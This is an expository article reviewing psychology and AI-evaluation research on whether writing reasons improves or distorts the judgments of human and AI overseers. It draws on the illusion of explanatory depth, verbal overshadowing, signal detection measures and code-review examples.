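# Does explaining a judgment improve or distort it? Evidence from people and AI models that oversee AI

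## What it means to explain a judgment, and how to tell whether it helped

Overseeing an AI system mostly means judging what it produces, such as whether an answer is correct, whether an action is safe, or which of two drafts is better. An *overseer* is any person or AI model that does this judging. The *verdict* is the overseer's decision, which may be a score, a preference between two outputs, or a label such as safe or unsafe. Many oversight procedures also require *articulation*, which means putting the reasons for the judgment into words before, during or after the verdict. Psychologists have studied for decades how articulation affects human judgment, and AI researchers now run similar experiments on language models.

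*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), a collection of human preferences for training AI models, includes in its rating guidelines two AI answers to the request "Discuss the benefits of renewable energy sources." Both are short and broadly correct. One mentions solar and wind power and adds that moving away from fossil fuels will benefit public health. The other also mentions hydro power and calls renewable energy sustainable. Suppose a reviewer senses that the hydro answer is worse but must type a reason before submitting a choice. The guidelines' sample reason is that "one could consider" the first answer better for its extra information about the transition to renewables. A reviewer who preferred the hydro answer could just as easily have written that it covers one more source of energy. The typed reason may be what led the reviewer to the choice, or it may be the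 first presentable reason that came to mind. Even in the second case, writing it down can change the choice.

### Four activities that pass for explaining

An overseer can set out the considerations before deciding, and this reasoning can then affect the verdict. A language model writes its reply a fragment at a time, and everything it has written so far is part of the input for the next fragment, so a score at the end of a paragraph of analysis depends on that paragraph. The intermediate text is the model's *chain of thought*. A language model that scores, compares or classifies outputs is an *AI judge*. A *reasoning judge* writes a chain of thought before its verdict, and a *direct judge* gives the verdict at once.

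Thinking aloud is less demanding than explaining. Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, describe people who voice whatever passes through their minds as they work, without having to make sense to a listener. Someone multiplying 24 by 36 this way will mutter "carry the 2" and "let's see". According to Ericsson and Simon, these people go through the same sequence of thoughts as people who work silently, whereas people who must describe and explain their thinking often perform differently, and mostly better. Fox, Ericsson and Best, in *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?*, later pooled 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants and found the same difference. Thinking aloud had a correlation of −0.03 with performance, indistinguishable from zero, while explaining raised performance above that of silent groups. Ericsson was assessing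 his own theory in that analysis, and there is evidence against it. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, tested thinking aloud on four tasks and found that accuracy changed in two of them, simple addition and a choice between gambles. An average effect near zero is compatible with changes on individual tasks. Overseers who write reasons usually explain their judgments to a reader, though, and this research predicts that explaining will change those judgments.

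Justifying means giving reasons after the verdict. Unless the overseer then revises the verdict, those reasons can't affect it, but they may be untrue. When participants in the experiment by Russo and colleagues reconstructed their thinking afterwards, their reports contained substantial forgetting or fabrication in all four tasks. The written reasons that accompany a verdict are its *rationale*, whether they were written before or after it, and a rationale is *faithful* if it reports what actually produced the verdict.

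Raters don't necessarily form a judgment and its explanation in the order that a form asks for them. In HelpSteer2-Preference, 57.6% of the justifications named the better answer only in the opening sentence, while 7.3% left it until the last sentence. Most of these raters seem to have decided before they began writing.

Reading someone else's explanation differs from writing one, because the reader did none of the thinking. A human overseer may receive an AI system's defence of its own answer, or an AI judge's rationale for a score. The text may contain evidence the overseer lacked, or it may only sound convincing. An experiment in which explanations help readers therefore provides little evidence about whether writing them helps the writer.

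### Where oversight requires reasons today

Human rating tasks differ in how much writing they require. Wang and colleagues required a justification with every choice, and their raters wrote about 100 words on average. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) required one or two sentences. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced a multilingual dataset in which raters explained their choice in 44% of comparisons. Notes were optional in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use stored facts about a user.

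Prompts for AI judges often ask for written reasoning before a score. The sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, asks for step-by-step reasoning and then a score from 1 to 10. The prompt in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) puts detailed feedback before the rating, and the one in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) puts an explanation before the choice of A, B or a tie. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), however, AI judges graded Thai bar-exam essays by giving the score first and then a one-paragraph justification. A model that reasons in hidden text before its visible reply may have deliberated before scoring anyway, so the order of the output is weak evidence of what came first. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) has a cleaner setup for an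 experiment, with two scoring prompts that are the same except that one asks for a short explanation before the number.

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, its main provision on human oversight, requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that lets overseers understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly and override it, but it does not require overseers to write reasons (European Commission consolidated text, July 2026). The requirements on providers will apply to uses such as hiring and education from 2 December 2027, and to AI in certain regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. *Article 86* of the same text gives people seriously affected by certain AI-based decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision from the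 organisation using the system. The organisation could write that explanation long after the decision and still meet its duty.

### Two expectations about what articulation does

One hope is that explaining a judgment exposes hidden errors. Trying to explain how something works can show people that they understand it less well than they thought (the *illusion of explanatory depth*), and a written reason gives others something to check. Another pair of answers in the HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines is a favorable example. The task was to write a list marked with lower-case letters starting from D. One answer used capitals, and it also listed respiration as a way to increase oxygen. A reviewer who has to name the fault will look at the markers, and anyone can confirm the error in seconds. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), a guide to testing AI applications, recommends prompts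 that require a justification for each criterion, partly because the justifications can be checked. It lists "auditable justification fields" among the strengths of such prompts.

The opposing expectation starts from *tacit judgment*, a judgment that a person or model can make reliably without being able to fully explain it. Native speakers, for example, can tell that a sentence is wrong long before they can name the rule. A judge of this kind who must give reasons will give the ones that are easy to put into words, and may then base the verdict on them. Describing a face in words can make people worse at recognising it later, which psychologists call *verbal overshadowing*. Ericsson and Simon, who think explaining mostly helps, also hold that it pushes people towards orderly strategies that are "easier to communicate". That helps when the orderly strategy is the right one, but it may not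 be the right one for the renewable-energy answers.

Two findings from Wang and colleagues bear on the worry, and both are ambiguous. An AI classifier found mentions of style, such as friendliness or persuasiveness, in only 5.9% of the raters' justifications, although earlier research had found that style sways human choices considerably. Wang and colleagues credit their guidelines, which told raters to put substance first. But the figure would be the same if style had influenced raters and they had left it out of their justifications. The team also trained one version of a judge to write out a rater's justification and then name the better answer, and another to name the better answer only. On RewardBench, which tests whether a model prefers the better of two answers, the justifying version scored 88.1 and the label-only version 90.0. The widest gap was in mathematics and coding (84.9 against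 90.9). The justifying version also trailed by about two points on ordinary chat and on safety, but it was ahead on the hardest chat comparisons (82.2 against 80.0). If putting a judgment into words mainly damaged impressions of quality, the largest loss would probably not be in mathematics and coding. That loss more likely occurred because a rater's hundred-word justification is a poor example of how to check a proof.

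Both expectations can be right about different tasks. They rest on different assumptions about how much of the basis for a good verdict can be put into words, and that varies by task. For example, it is easier to explain an objection to a misplaced capital letter than to the feel of a paragraph.

### Measuring whether the verdict improved

*Accuracy* is the share of verdicts that are right. It doesn't distinguish between kinds of mistakes, so researchers also report *recall*, the share of bad outputs that the overseer flags, and the *false-positive rate*, the share of acceptable outputs that it flags.

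Suppose 100 outputs contain 20 bad ones and 80 acceptable ones. Overseer A gives only a verdict on each output, while Overseer B must list possible problems before deciding.

| | Overseer A | Overseer B | Overseer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs flagged (of 20) | 12 | 18 | 18 |
| Acceptable outputs flagged (of 80) | 8 | 32 | 8 |
| Recall | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 40% | 10% |
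| Accuracy | 84% | 66% | 90% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.53 | 1.53 | 2.56 |
| Threshold (c) | 0.51 | −0.51 | 0 |

Anyone who looked only at the bad outputs would conclude that the list worked, since B caught six more of them than A. But B also flagged 24 more acceptable outputs. Signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception, separates the two things that could have happened. It treats each output as giving the overseer an impression of badness that varies along a scale. Bad outputs give stronger impressions on average, but the two ranges overlap, and the overseer flags whatever exceeds some cut-off. *Discrimination* is how far apart the two ranges lie, and *threshold* is where the overseer puts the cut-off. If both ranges are bell curves of equal width, then

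d′ = z(recall) − z(false-positive rate)

c = −½ [z(recall) + z(false-positive rate)]

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so that z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.60) is 0.25. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means a readier flag. For A the formula gives 0.25 + 1.28, and for B it gives 1.28 + 0.25. The two overseers tell good from bad equally well, and B merely looks stricter. Overseer C, who reaches B's recall at A's false-positive rate, shows what a real improvement would look like.

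Accuracy also doesn't show which overseer is better. B scores far lower than A, 66% against 84%, only because acceptable outputs are so common here. With 50 bad outputs and 50 acceptable ones, both would score 75%. The better choice depends on how much harm a missed bad output does compared with a false alarm, and an organisation that wants B's behaviour can get it by telling A to flag more outputs, without any written explanation.

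Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue for applying this separation to people who oversee AI, including those who look for unfair outputs. In that case, somebody must choose a standard of fairness before anyone can count errors. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same safe and unsafe requests under different standing instructions. Clearer instructions made the models more likely to refuse without reliably improving their ability to tell the requests apart. Setting other factors aside, the type of instruction explained about 29% of the variation in threshold and 8% of the variation in discrimination. The three proprietary models were tested on only about 30 requests each, and the study did not test the effect of explaining a judgment. It does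 show that evaluators who count only refusals of harmful requests can easily mistake a change of wording for a gain in safety.

Training can improve discrimination, however. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) describes a course in spotting AI-generated images that used 50 generated pictures and only 7 real ones. That mix might have just taught analysts to answer "AI" more often, but their d′, which measures discrimination, rose by 0.36, and the shift in their threshold for answering "AI" was small and not statistically significant.

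Tests of whether an explanation helped should also measure *calibration*, which is how closely an overseer's stated confidence matches how often their judgments are right. For example, an overseer who claims 90% confidence in each of 50 verdicts should be right on about 45 of them. Writing reasons could damage calibration without changing any verdict, if it makes the overseer more confident.

All these measures need an answer key that identifies the bad outputs, and none exists for a choice like the one between the renewable-energy answers. Researchers then use agreement instead, which can be low even between one person's own judgments. Ten raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their comparisons three days later and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 cases. In the remaining cases, a rationale for the first choice would have defended a preference that did not last three days.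 Higher agreement doesn't prove better judgment either, because raters who all rely on the same easily stated reason will agree more often even if the reason is bad.

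## Explaining how something works exposes gaps in understanding

Yale psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named the illusion of explanatory depth in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002). *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study, describes their procedure. Participants learned to rate understanding on a seven-point scale, using examples of shallow, partial and deep knowledge. They then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of the items, they wrote out the mechanism step by step, including how each step causes the next. They next answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

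The second ratings were lower. The first study had only 16 participants, according to Akarinohon's *Illusion of explanatory depth*, an encyclopedia article, but other teams have since found the same thing. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found the illusion for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 people. Wilson and Marsh (2023), in *Perceptions of Explanation Completeness Help Decrease Knowledge Overestimation*, had 51 students explain five devices, and the average rating fell from 4.23 to 3.54. Changes varied a lot by student and device. After explaining a zipper, 65% of the students lowered their rating and 16% raised it. For a flush toilet, 39% lowered it and 31% raised it, and the average drop was not statistically significant.

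One objection is that people rate themselves carelessly the first time and more carefully the second. Rozenblit and Keil checked this by warning some participants that a test was coming. The warning shrank the drop in ratings but didn't remove it, according to passages of their paper quoted in the Skeptophilia blog post *The illusion of understanding* (2015).

The drop was also smaller for other kinds of knowledge, including facts (national capitals), stories (film plots) and procedures (how to cook pasta). Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, describe the illusion as absent for procedures and much weaker for facts and stories, although they question the argument that Rozenblit and Keil based on this pattern. The difference is probably because some knowledge is easier to check. Someone trying to recall the capital of Hungary either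 comes up with a name or doesn't, and someone who has cooked pasta has gone through every step and seen the result. But people can use a zipper without knowing how the slider joins the teeth, so using one doesn't test whether they understand it.

The word "how" may also confuse people when they rate their understanding of a device. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that a person who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not how radio waves work. People may therefore rate themselves highly because they know how to use the device. If so, their ratings drop after they write an explanation partly because writing it shows them which kind of understanding the researchers meant.

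### Doubt that spreads to other subjects

*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) found in three preregistered experiments that participants reported knowing less about how snow forms after trying to explain how a zipper works. The standard account doesn't predict this, because it holds that trying to explain a zipper shows people only what they don't know about zippers.

Meyers's 2024 thesis, *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, reports six preregistered experiments. Participants rated their understanding of speedometers lower after explaining helicopters or zippers. Contrary to earlier research, they also overrated their understanding of familiar film plots, though not of common procedures. In one experiment, Meyers added common procedures to the list of items and the illusion disappeared, so the ratings evidently depend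 on what else people are rating.

Meyers concludes that a failed explanation makes people temporarily aware of the gaps in what they tried to explain. It also makes them feel less knowledgeable about most other things, even though thinking about zippers, for example, doesn't reveal gaps in their knowledge of snow. The evidence for the first effect comes from an analysis that used ChatGPT to grade the written explanations. When participants had explained an item, their rating fell further the more they had overestimated how well they could explain it. There was no such relationship for items they hadn't explained. The initial rating is used to calculate both the drop and the overestimate, which could create a correlation by itself, but that overlap should have created one for the unexplained items too.

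Wilson and Marsh studied which features of an explanation make people lose confidence. Their students estimated how much of the possible information they had given, whether they had covered the important parts, and how accurate they had been, while the researchers counted the causal links in each explanation. Ratings fell most when students thought their explanation was incomplete or had left out something important, and when it contained few causal links. Perceived accuracy did not predict the drop. This matters for oversight because an explanation can be complete but wrong. The result is tentative because students who thought they had covered the important parts also tended to think they had got them right, which makes the two judgments hard to separate in a sample of 51. Students also answered these questions after lowering their ratings, which may have influenced their answers.

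### Less confident, but with the same opinion

A drop in rated understanding is more useful if it changes what people then decide. *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues, 2013) reported that it did. The researchers asked 198 Americans to rate their understanding of six policies, including a flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions, and to explain how two of them work. Average rated understanding fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale. The extremity of an opinion was its distance from the neutral midpoint, from 0 to 3. Among the 87 participants who gave their opinion both before and after explaining, average extremity fell from 1.41 to 1.28. These participants might have felt obliged to soften their views after writing a poor explanation, so the other 111 gave an opinion only afterwards, and their extremity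 averaged 1.19.

In a second experiment, some participants explained how a policy works while others listed reasons for their position on it. Those who explained the policy became more moderate, while the opinions of those who listed reasons did not change. Fernbach and colleagues suggest that people can draw reasons from values, hearsay and general principles without knowing much about the policy. In a third experiment, participants could donate a 20-cent bonus to a campaign group. Among people with the strongest initial views, those who had explained how the policy works were less likely to donate than those who had listed reasons.

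These effects were small, and only 47 people explained mechanisms in the second experiment. In *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, Crawford and Ruscio (2021) repeated that experiment with 306 people and again with 405, and the donation experiment with 343. None of the key effects was statistically significant. They also found that the original study was large enough to have detected only one of the effects at the size they observed. FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, a record of attempts to replicate the study, lists a second failure, by Walker and colleagues in 2023. According to that paper's title, "puncturing the knowledge illusion" does not reduce extremism.

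It is therefore doubtful that explaining a policy moderates people's opinions, although there is much better evidence that it lowers their ratings of how well they understand the policy. Losing confidence in their understanding may not make people more open to argument either. *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion* (2023), an MIT thesis, found that a persuasive message had less effect on participants who had first tried to explain the policy, the opposite of what the thesis had predicted.

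### Explaining as a way of learning

Better evidence that explaining improves performance comes from education research on *self-explanation*, which means explaining new material to oneself while studying it. In 1989 Michelene Chi and colleagues observed students working through solved problems. The students who learned most connected the steps to general principles and spelled out when each step applies. But good students may simply explain more, so in a 1994 experiment Chi's team had some 13- and 14-year-olds explain each line of a text about blood circulation and others read the text twice. The explainers learned more, but they also spent almost twice as long on the text.

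Bisra (2020), in *Inducing self-explanation*, describes both studies and presents a meta-analysis first published with colleagues in 2018. It pooled 69 comparisons with 5,917 participants in total. Prompting or directing learners to explain raised their results by 0.55 standard deviations on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.65. If scores follow a bell curve, an average learner who explained would do better than about 71% of the comparison group. The benefit varied with the study design and the prompt:

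| | Comparisons | Average gain (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison group had no extra help | 41 | 0.67 |
| Comparison group received a ready-made explanation | 6 | 0.35 |
| Comparison group used another study technique | 7 | 0.30 |
| Prompt asked what a concept means | 13 | 0.87 |
| Prompt asked for an explanation of part of the material | 12 | 0.68 |
| Prompt asked learners to justify a choice | 20 | 0.42 |
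| Prompt asked about learners' own planning or performance | 3 | 0.19 |
| Explaining took longer than the alternative | 16 | 0.72 |
| Both groups took equally long | 5 | 0.41 |

For an organisation deciding how to use a reviewer's time, the relevant comparisons are those with another activity, where the gain was about a third of a standard deviation. Some of the overall benefit may come from extra study time, but most studies didn't report time by group, and the difference between the last two rows could be chance. In a 2012 experiment that Bisra describes, McEldoon and colleagues had the comparison group fill the extra time with more mathematics problems, and the advantage of explaining nearly disappeared. The only dependable difference between types of prompt was between asking about concepts and asking about the learner's own planning or performance. The nine computer science studies had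 a gain of 0.76 standard deviations, although differences between academic subjects were not statistically significant.

The benefit may also fade. Rittle-Johnson, Durkin and Loehr (2017), in *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning*, found small to moderate gains on tests taken right after studying, but much less evidence that the gains last or occur in ordinary classrooms.

The benefit of self-explanation could reverse in reviewing, because a reviewer can't assume that the work is right, as students usually can with a textbook. When a textbook skips a step, students work out what the step must have been, which Bisra gives as one of the main ways self-explanation helps. A reviewer who does the same with faulty work will mentally fill in the missing step and approve work that lacks it.

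Students can also hold an idea that is coherent but wrong. Chi went back to the data from the circulation experiment and found that more than half of the participants had held such an idea about how blood circulates. People in this position can give an explanation that makes sense to them. About two thirds of the students who explained the text did correct their idea, but they had a correct text in front of them, and an overseer checking an AI system's work often has no comparable reference.

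### What this means for a reviewer of AI-written code

Explaining code can make a reviewer less confident without making the reviewer more accurate. Suppose a reviewer judges 100 pieces of code and gets 20 wrong. Explaining the code makes the reviewer doubt 25 of the verdicts, and a colleague checks those. If the doubts fall at random, about 5 of the 25 verdicts will be wrong, so the colleague can correct only about 5 errors. If explaining lowers confidence more where the reviewer is mistaken, 15 of the 25 might be wrong, and the same amount of checking could correct three times as many errors. A general loss of confidence could even do harm, by making the reviewer reject more good code as well as bad without getting better at telling them apart.

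An AI coding assistant might write a function that charges a customer's card and tries again if the bank's server doesn't answer within ten seconds. The reviewer has read it, the tests pass, and the code looks tidy. Asked how it works, the reviewer might write that it retries failed payments, which is true but describes what the function is for. Asked why it deserves approval, the reviewer might mention the tests and the tidy code, which also requires no knowledge of the mechanism. The instructions that Wilson and Marsh adapted from Rozenblit and Keil are more demanding because they require an explanation of "how each step causes the next step in one continuous chain".

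A reviewer who follows those instructions will have to consider what happens when the bank takes the payment but its reply gets lost. The function will send a second request, and the customer will pay twice unless the bank can tell that both requests are for the same purchase. If the reviewer can't say how the bank would tell, explaining has exposed a gap in their understanding at a point where the code could fail. The reviewer still has to look up or test whether it does, since the payment software may attach an identifier to each purchase automatically.

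Another reviewer might wrongly believe that banks always discard repeated requests. This reviewer's explanation has no missing step, so writing it probably won't cause any doubt. A better check for this case is the question in Rozenblit and Keil's procedure that participants could answer only if they knew the mechanism. For the payment function, the reviewer could predict how many times the customer will pay if the bank's first reply gets lost, and run a test that simulates that loss. A wrong prediction would reveal the mistake even though the explanation seemed complete.

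The spread of doubt that Meyers found is a problem when reviewers go through several functions in a row. Someone who has just struggled to explain the payment function may feel less sure about the next one, which only formats receipts. A low confidence rating for a function that the reviewer hasn't tried to explain may therefore reflect doubt left over from the previous one. Teams that use reviewers' confidence to decide what needs a second look should ask for a separate explanation of each function where a mistake would be serious.

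Experience probably helps, since a programmer who has written many such functions knows them more from practice. It may not be enough, because *Understanding, fast and shallow* reports that researchers have found the illusion of understanding in experts too. Easy access to an AI assistant could make the illusion worse. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, a 2026 essay, suggests that people may feel they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI. Reviewers should therefore write their own explanation before asking the assistant for one, especially since a chatbot's explanation can itself strengthen the illusion.

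These recommendations extrapolate from studies of zippers and school biology to software. Researchers could test them directly by giving reviewers AI-written code with known faults, having half explain each function before deciding, and giving the other half the same amount of time to inspect the code however they like. They would need to measure recall and false positives, and also record each reviewer's confidence before and after the explanation to see whether it falls further when the first verdict was wrong.

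## Putting faces, tastes and other hard-to-describe impressions into words

A reviewer who can't explain how a payment function works probably doesn't fully understand it. But people can recognise a face without being able to describe it well enough for a stranger to pick it out. Tacit judgments like this may get worse when people try to put them into words.

In *Verbal overshadowing of visual memories*, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990) showed participants a 44-second video of a staged bank robbery. Twenty minutes later, some participants spent five minutes describing the robber in writing, while others listed US states and their capitals. Everyone then looked at photographs of eight people, including the robber, and either chose one or said the robber wasn't there. Of those who had listed capitals, 64% chose the robber, compared with 39% of those who had described him. In another experiment,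 writing the description straight after the video lowered the share who chose the robber from 71% to 49%.

### A large replication in two orders

The original samples were small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 22-point drop in the second experiment ran from about 1 point to 44. Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and colleagues (2014), in *Registered replication report*, therefore repeated the work in 31 laboratories, using the original video and photographs and a procedure developed with Schooler. The team meant to copy the experiment with the delayed description, but the procedure mistakenly had participants describe the robber first and then do a crossword for 20 minutes. One laboratory noticed the error, and 22 laboratories ran the experiment again in the intended order. The team decided to do this before anyone had analysed the first results.

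| | Description written | Chose the robber, no description | Chose the robber, after describing him | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | Right after the video | 71% | 49% | −22 |
| 31 laboratories | Right after the video | 55% | 51% | −4.0 (−7.2 to −0.9) |
| Original experiment | 20 minutes later | 64% | 39% | −25 |
| 22 laboratories | 20 minutes later | 54% | 38% | −16.3 (−20.5 to −12.1) |

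All 22 laboratories found a drop when the description was delayed. When it was immediate, ten of the 31 laboratories found a difference in the opposite direction, and none had enough participants to rule out zero effect on its own. The pooled data still show a small effect for the immediate version, though anyone who only counted successes and failures would have concluded that it failed to replicate.

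People who described the robber late were working from a 20-minute-old memory and also saw the lineup immediately afterwards, so Alogna and colleagues couldn't tell which of these caused the larger drop. If the age of the memory matters, describing a suspect could make identification less accurate for most real witnesses, who rarely give a description right after the crime. If the harm comes from describing someone just before the lineup, few witnesses are at risk, because police seldom hold a lineup straight after taking a description. But overseers would be at risk if they had to write a reason on a form moments before giving a score.

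### Worse recognition or more caution?

These lineups always included the robber, so "not there" was always a wrong answer. Describing the robber might have made people more reluctant to choose anyone, which would lower their score even if they recognised the face just as well. The replication provides some slight evidence of this. Among participants who answered wrongly, those who had described the robber were less likely to have picked an innocent person, by 12 points in the first set of experiments and 15 in the second.

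Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes, in *The Effects of Verbal Descriptions on Performance in Lineups and Showups*, settled much of this by including tests without the robber. They ran four experiments with nearly 3,900 people in total. Two used a lineup of six photographs, and two used a single photograph and asked whether it showed the robber. Each pair of percentages below gives the result without a description, then with one.

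| Test | Description written | Identified the robber | Identified an innocent suspect | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six photographs | Right after the video | 49% → 52% | 11% → 9% | No significant change |
| Six photographs | 20 minutes later | 62% → 38% | 9% → 7% | Worse |
| One photograph | Right after the video | 65% → 57% | 29% → 18% | No significant change |
| One photograph | 20 minutes later | 68% → 43% | 25% → 17% | Worse |

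The tests with one photograph are yes-or-no judgments, so discrimination (d′) and threshold (c) can be calculated directly from these percentages. When people wrote the description at once, c rose from 0.08 to 0.37, meaning they were more reluctant to say yes, and d′ rose from 0.94 to 1.09, which could easily be chance. When they wrote it late, c rose from 0.10 to 0.57 and d′ fell from 1.14 to 0.78. So describing the robber made people more cautious in both cases, but it made them worse at telling the robber from an innocent person only when they wrote the description late. The 4-point drop in the 31 laboratories may have been due entirely to caution, while the 16-point drop probably combined caution with a real loss of recognition.

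High-confidence identifications were about as accurate after a late description as without one. With a six-photograph lineup, 91% were right after a late description and 95% without one, a difference that was not statistically significant. With one photograph, 87% were right in both cases.

Describing a face may make people more cautious for the same reason that trying to explain a zipper makes them less confident. Clare and Lewandowsky, who proposed in 2004 that describing a face shifts the threshold for identifying someone, suggested that describing it shows people how hard the task is.

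### Why a description might do harm

*Why do words hurt?* (Chin and Schooler, 2008) compares this threshold account with two others. According to one, people who have described a face later rely on their description instead of what they saw. In an experiment by Meissner, Brigham and Kelley, describing a face did the most harm when participants had to fill 25 lines, even if they were guessing. Another team found that people whose descriptions contained more wrong details were worse at recognising the face.

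Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes tested whether this could explain the effect of delay. Descriptions written immediately contained more words for features that distinguished the robber from the others in the lineup, such as the chin and cheeks, than late ones did, but the use of general words such as "white" and "male" did not differ significantly. The team then gave 128 students who had never seen the video one description each and asked them to pick out the robber from eight photographs. Of those given an immediate description, 14% succeeded, compared with 3% of those given a late one. Random guessing would succeed about 13% of the time in a perfectly fair lineup, so even the better descriptions were nearly useless to a stranger. A witness who relied on such a description instead of their memory of the face would be using worse information.

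The effect of describing a wine seems to depend on the taster's experience. Melcher and Schooler had people taste a wine, describe it or do something else, and then try to pick it out from other wines. Describing the wine made regular drinkers with no training worse at recognising it, but not trained experts or people who didn't drink wine. This fits the account above, since the regular drinkers could presumably taste differences that they had no words for. The groups could have differed in other ways, so the researchers later gave people different kinds of training in recognising mushrooms. Describing a mushroom hurt recognition among people trained only by eye, but helped those taught concepts for talking about mushrooms.

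But relying on a bad description can't be the whole explanation. Many studies have found no relationship between how good a description is and whether its writer later recognises the face. Describing one face can also make people worse at recognising another they never described, and in one experiment describing a car had the same effect. The visual memory also seems to survive the description. In *Attenuating verbal overshadowing*, Brandimonte, Schooler and Gabbino treat the visual and verbal memories as coexisting and competing. They point to an experiment from the 1990 paper in which giving participants less time to respond reduced the harm, perhaps because the visual memory comes to mind first.

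The other account is that describing a face shifts attention from the whole to the features that have names. Macrae and Lewis (2001) produced a similar effect without any description. They showed people the robbery video, then large letters made up of small ones. People who had to name the small letters were then worse at identifying the robber than a comparison group, and people who named the large letters were better. A shift of attention would explain why the harm spreads to other faces. It would also explain why listening to music or doing a maze before the lineup can remove the harm, since people would have time to return to their usual way of looking. However, Chin and Schooler acknowledge that few researchers had tried to measure the shift itself.

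Describing a face may make witnesses more cautious about picking anyone from a lineup. Clare and Lewandowsky found that describing the robber improved accuracy when he was missing from the lineup, and made no difference when participants had to choose someone. But other researchers have found harm even when participants had to choose, and caution can't explain that. Chin and Schooler expect different causes to operate in different situations. The experiments with innocent suspects support this view, because participants who gave a description were more cautious with or without the delay, but were worse at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones only with it.

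What an overseer could do about the problem depends on its cause. If they are relying on their own description, they could correct it by looking at the output again. But a second look may not help if their attention has shifted to features that are easy to name, because they may just notice more of them.

### Jams, posters and teachers

An overseer usually has the output on screen while judging it, so studies of preferences are a closer comparison than studies of memory. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students taste and rate five strawberry jams that ranged from good to bad according to trained tasters. The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks describe the experiment in The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*. Before rating the jams, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, and the others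 wrote about why they had chosen their university major. The correlation between the students' ratings and the trained tasters' ranking was 0.55 for those who wrote about their major and 0.11 for those who wrote about the jams.

Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that people look for reasons that come to mind easily and sound plausible, such as how chunky a jam is, and then give those features more weight than they had in the first reaction. In a second study, with 243 students, those who analysed their reasons made university course choices that agreed less with evaluations by students who had taken the courses.

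Newell and Shanks raise two problems with the jam experiment. Participants may have adjusted their ratings to match their written reasons because they thought someone would check for consistency. Most also tasted all five jams before writing anything, so they may have been relying on muddled memories. In an early version, five people wrote their reasons after tasting each jam, and their ratings agreed more closely with the experts', but that is too few people to show much. It's also unclear why students should like the same jams as experts.

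Timothy Wilson's next experiment avoided most of these problems. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) showed 43 women five posters, which stayed in view throughout. Two were paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". About half of the women wrote why they liked or disliked each poster, and the others wrote about their studies and career plans. Those who wrote reasons knew they wouldn't have to hand them in, and the experimenter threw the sheets away before the women rated the posters. The women then chose a poster to take home while nobody was watching. Of those who had written about their studies and career plans, 95% took a painting, compared with 64% of those who had written reasons.

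About 25 days later, the researchers phoned to ask whether the women still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and how much they would sell it for. On these measures combined, the women who had written reasons were less satisfied. The women were judging their own choices, so this standard doesn't depend on experts.

The written reasons suggest that the good points of the humorous posters were easier to put into words than those of the paintings. The women gave about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them, but nearly as many reasons against the paintings as for them. Someone who likes a Monet, for example, may find it easier to say that a haystack is a dull subject than to say what is good about the painting. On average, the attitude implied by a woman's reasons correlated 0.93 with her ratings. The reasons had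 probably changed the ratings, though a manager who saw such a close match might take it as a sign of careful judgment.

This evidence has weaknesses too. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues think that the women's usual taste returned once they had forgotten their reasons, so those who had switched to a humorous poster regretted it. Only six such women answered the phone survey. Women who wrote reasons but still took a painting were also less satisfied than the other women who took one, and the explanation doesn't clearly predict this. The effect seemed to be concentrated among women who had taken few art courses, as the wine study would suggest, but the sample was too small to establish this.

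Nalini Ambady found a similar effect for first impressions of people. According to Newell and Shanks, people who watch ten-second clips of a teacher can predict fairly well how students will rate that teacher after a semester. When Ambady made some viewers spend a minute listing reasons before rating each teacher, their predictions were much less accurate. Viewers who waited a minute without listing reasons did as well as those who answered at once, so the delay didn't cause the drop in accuracy.

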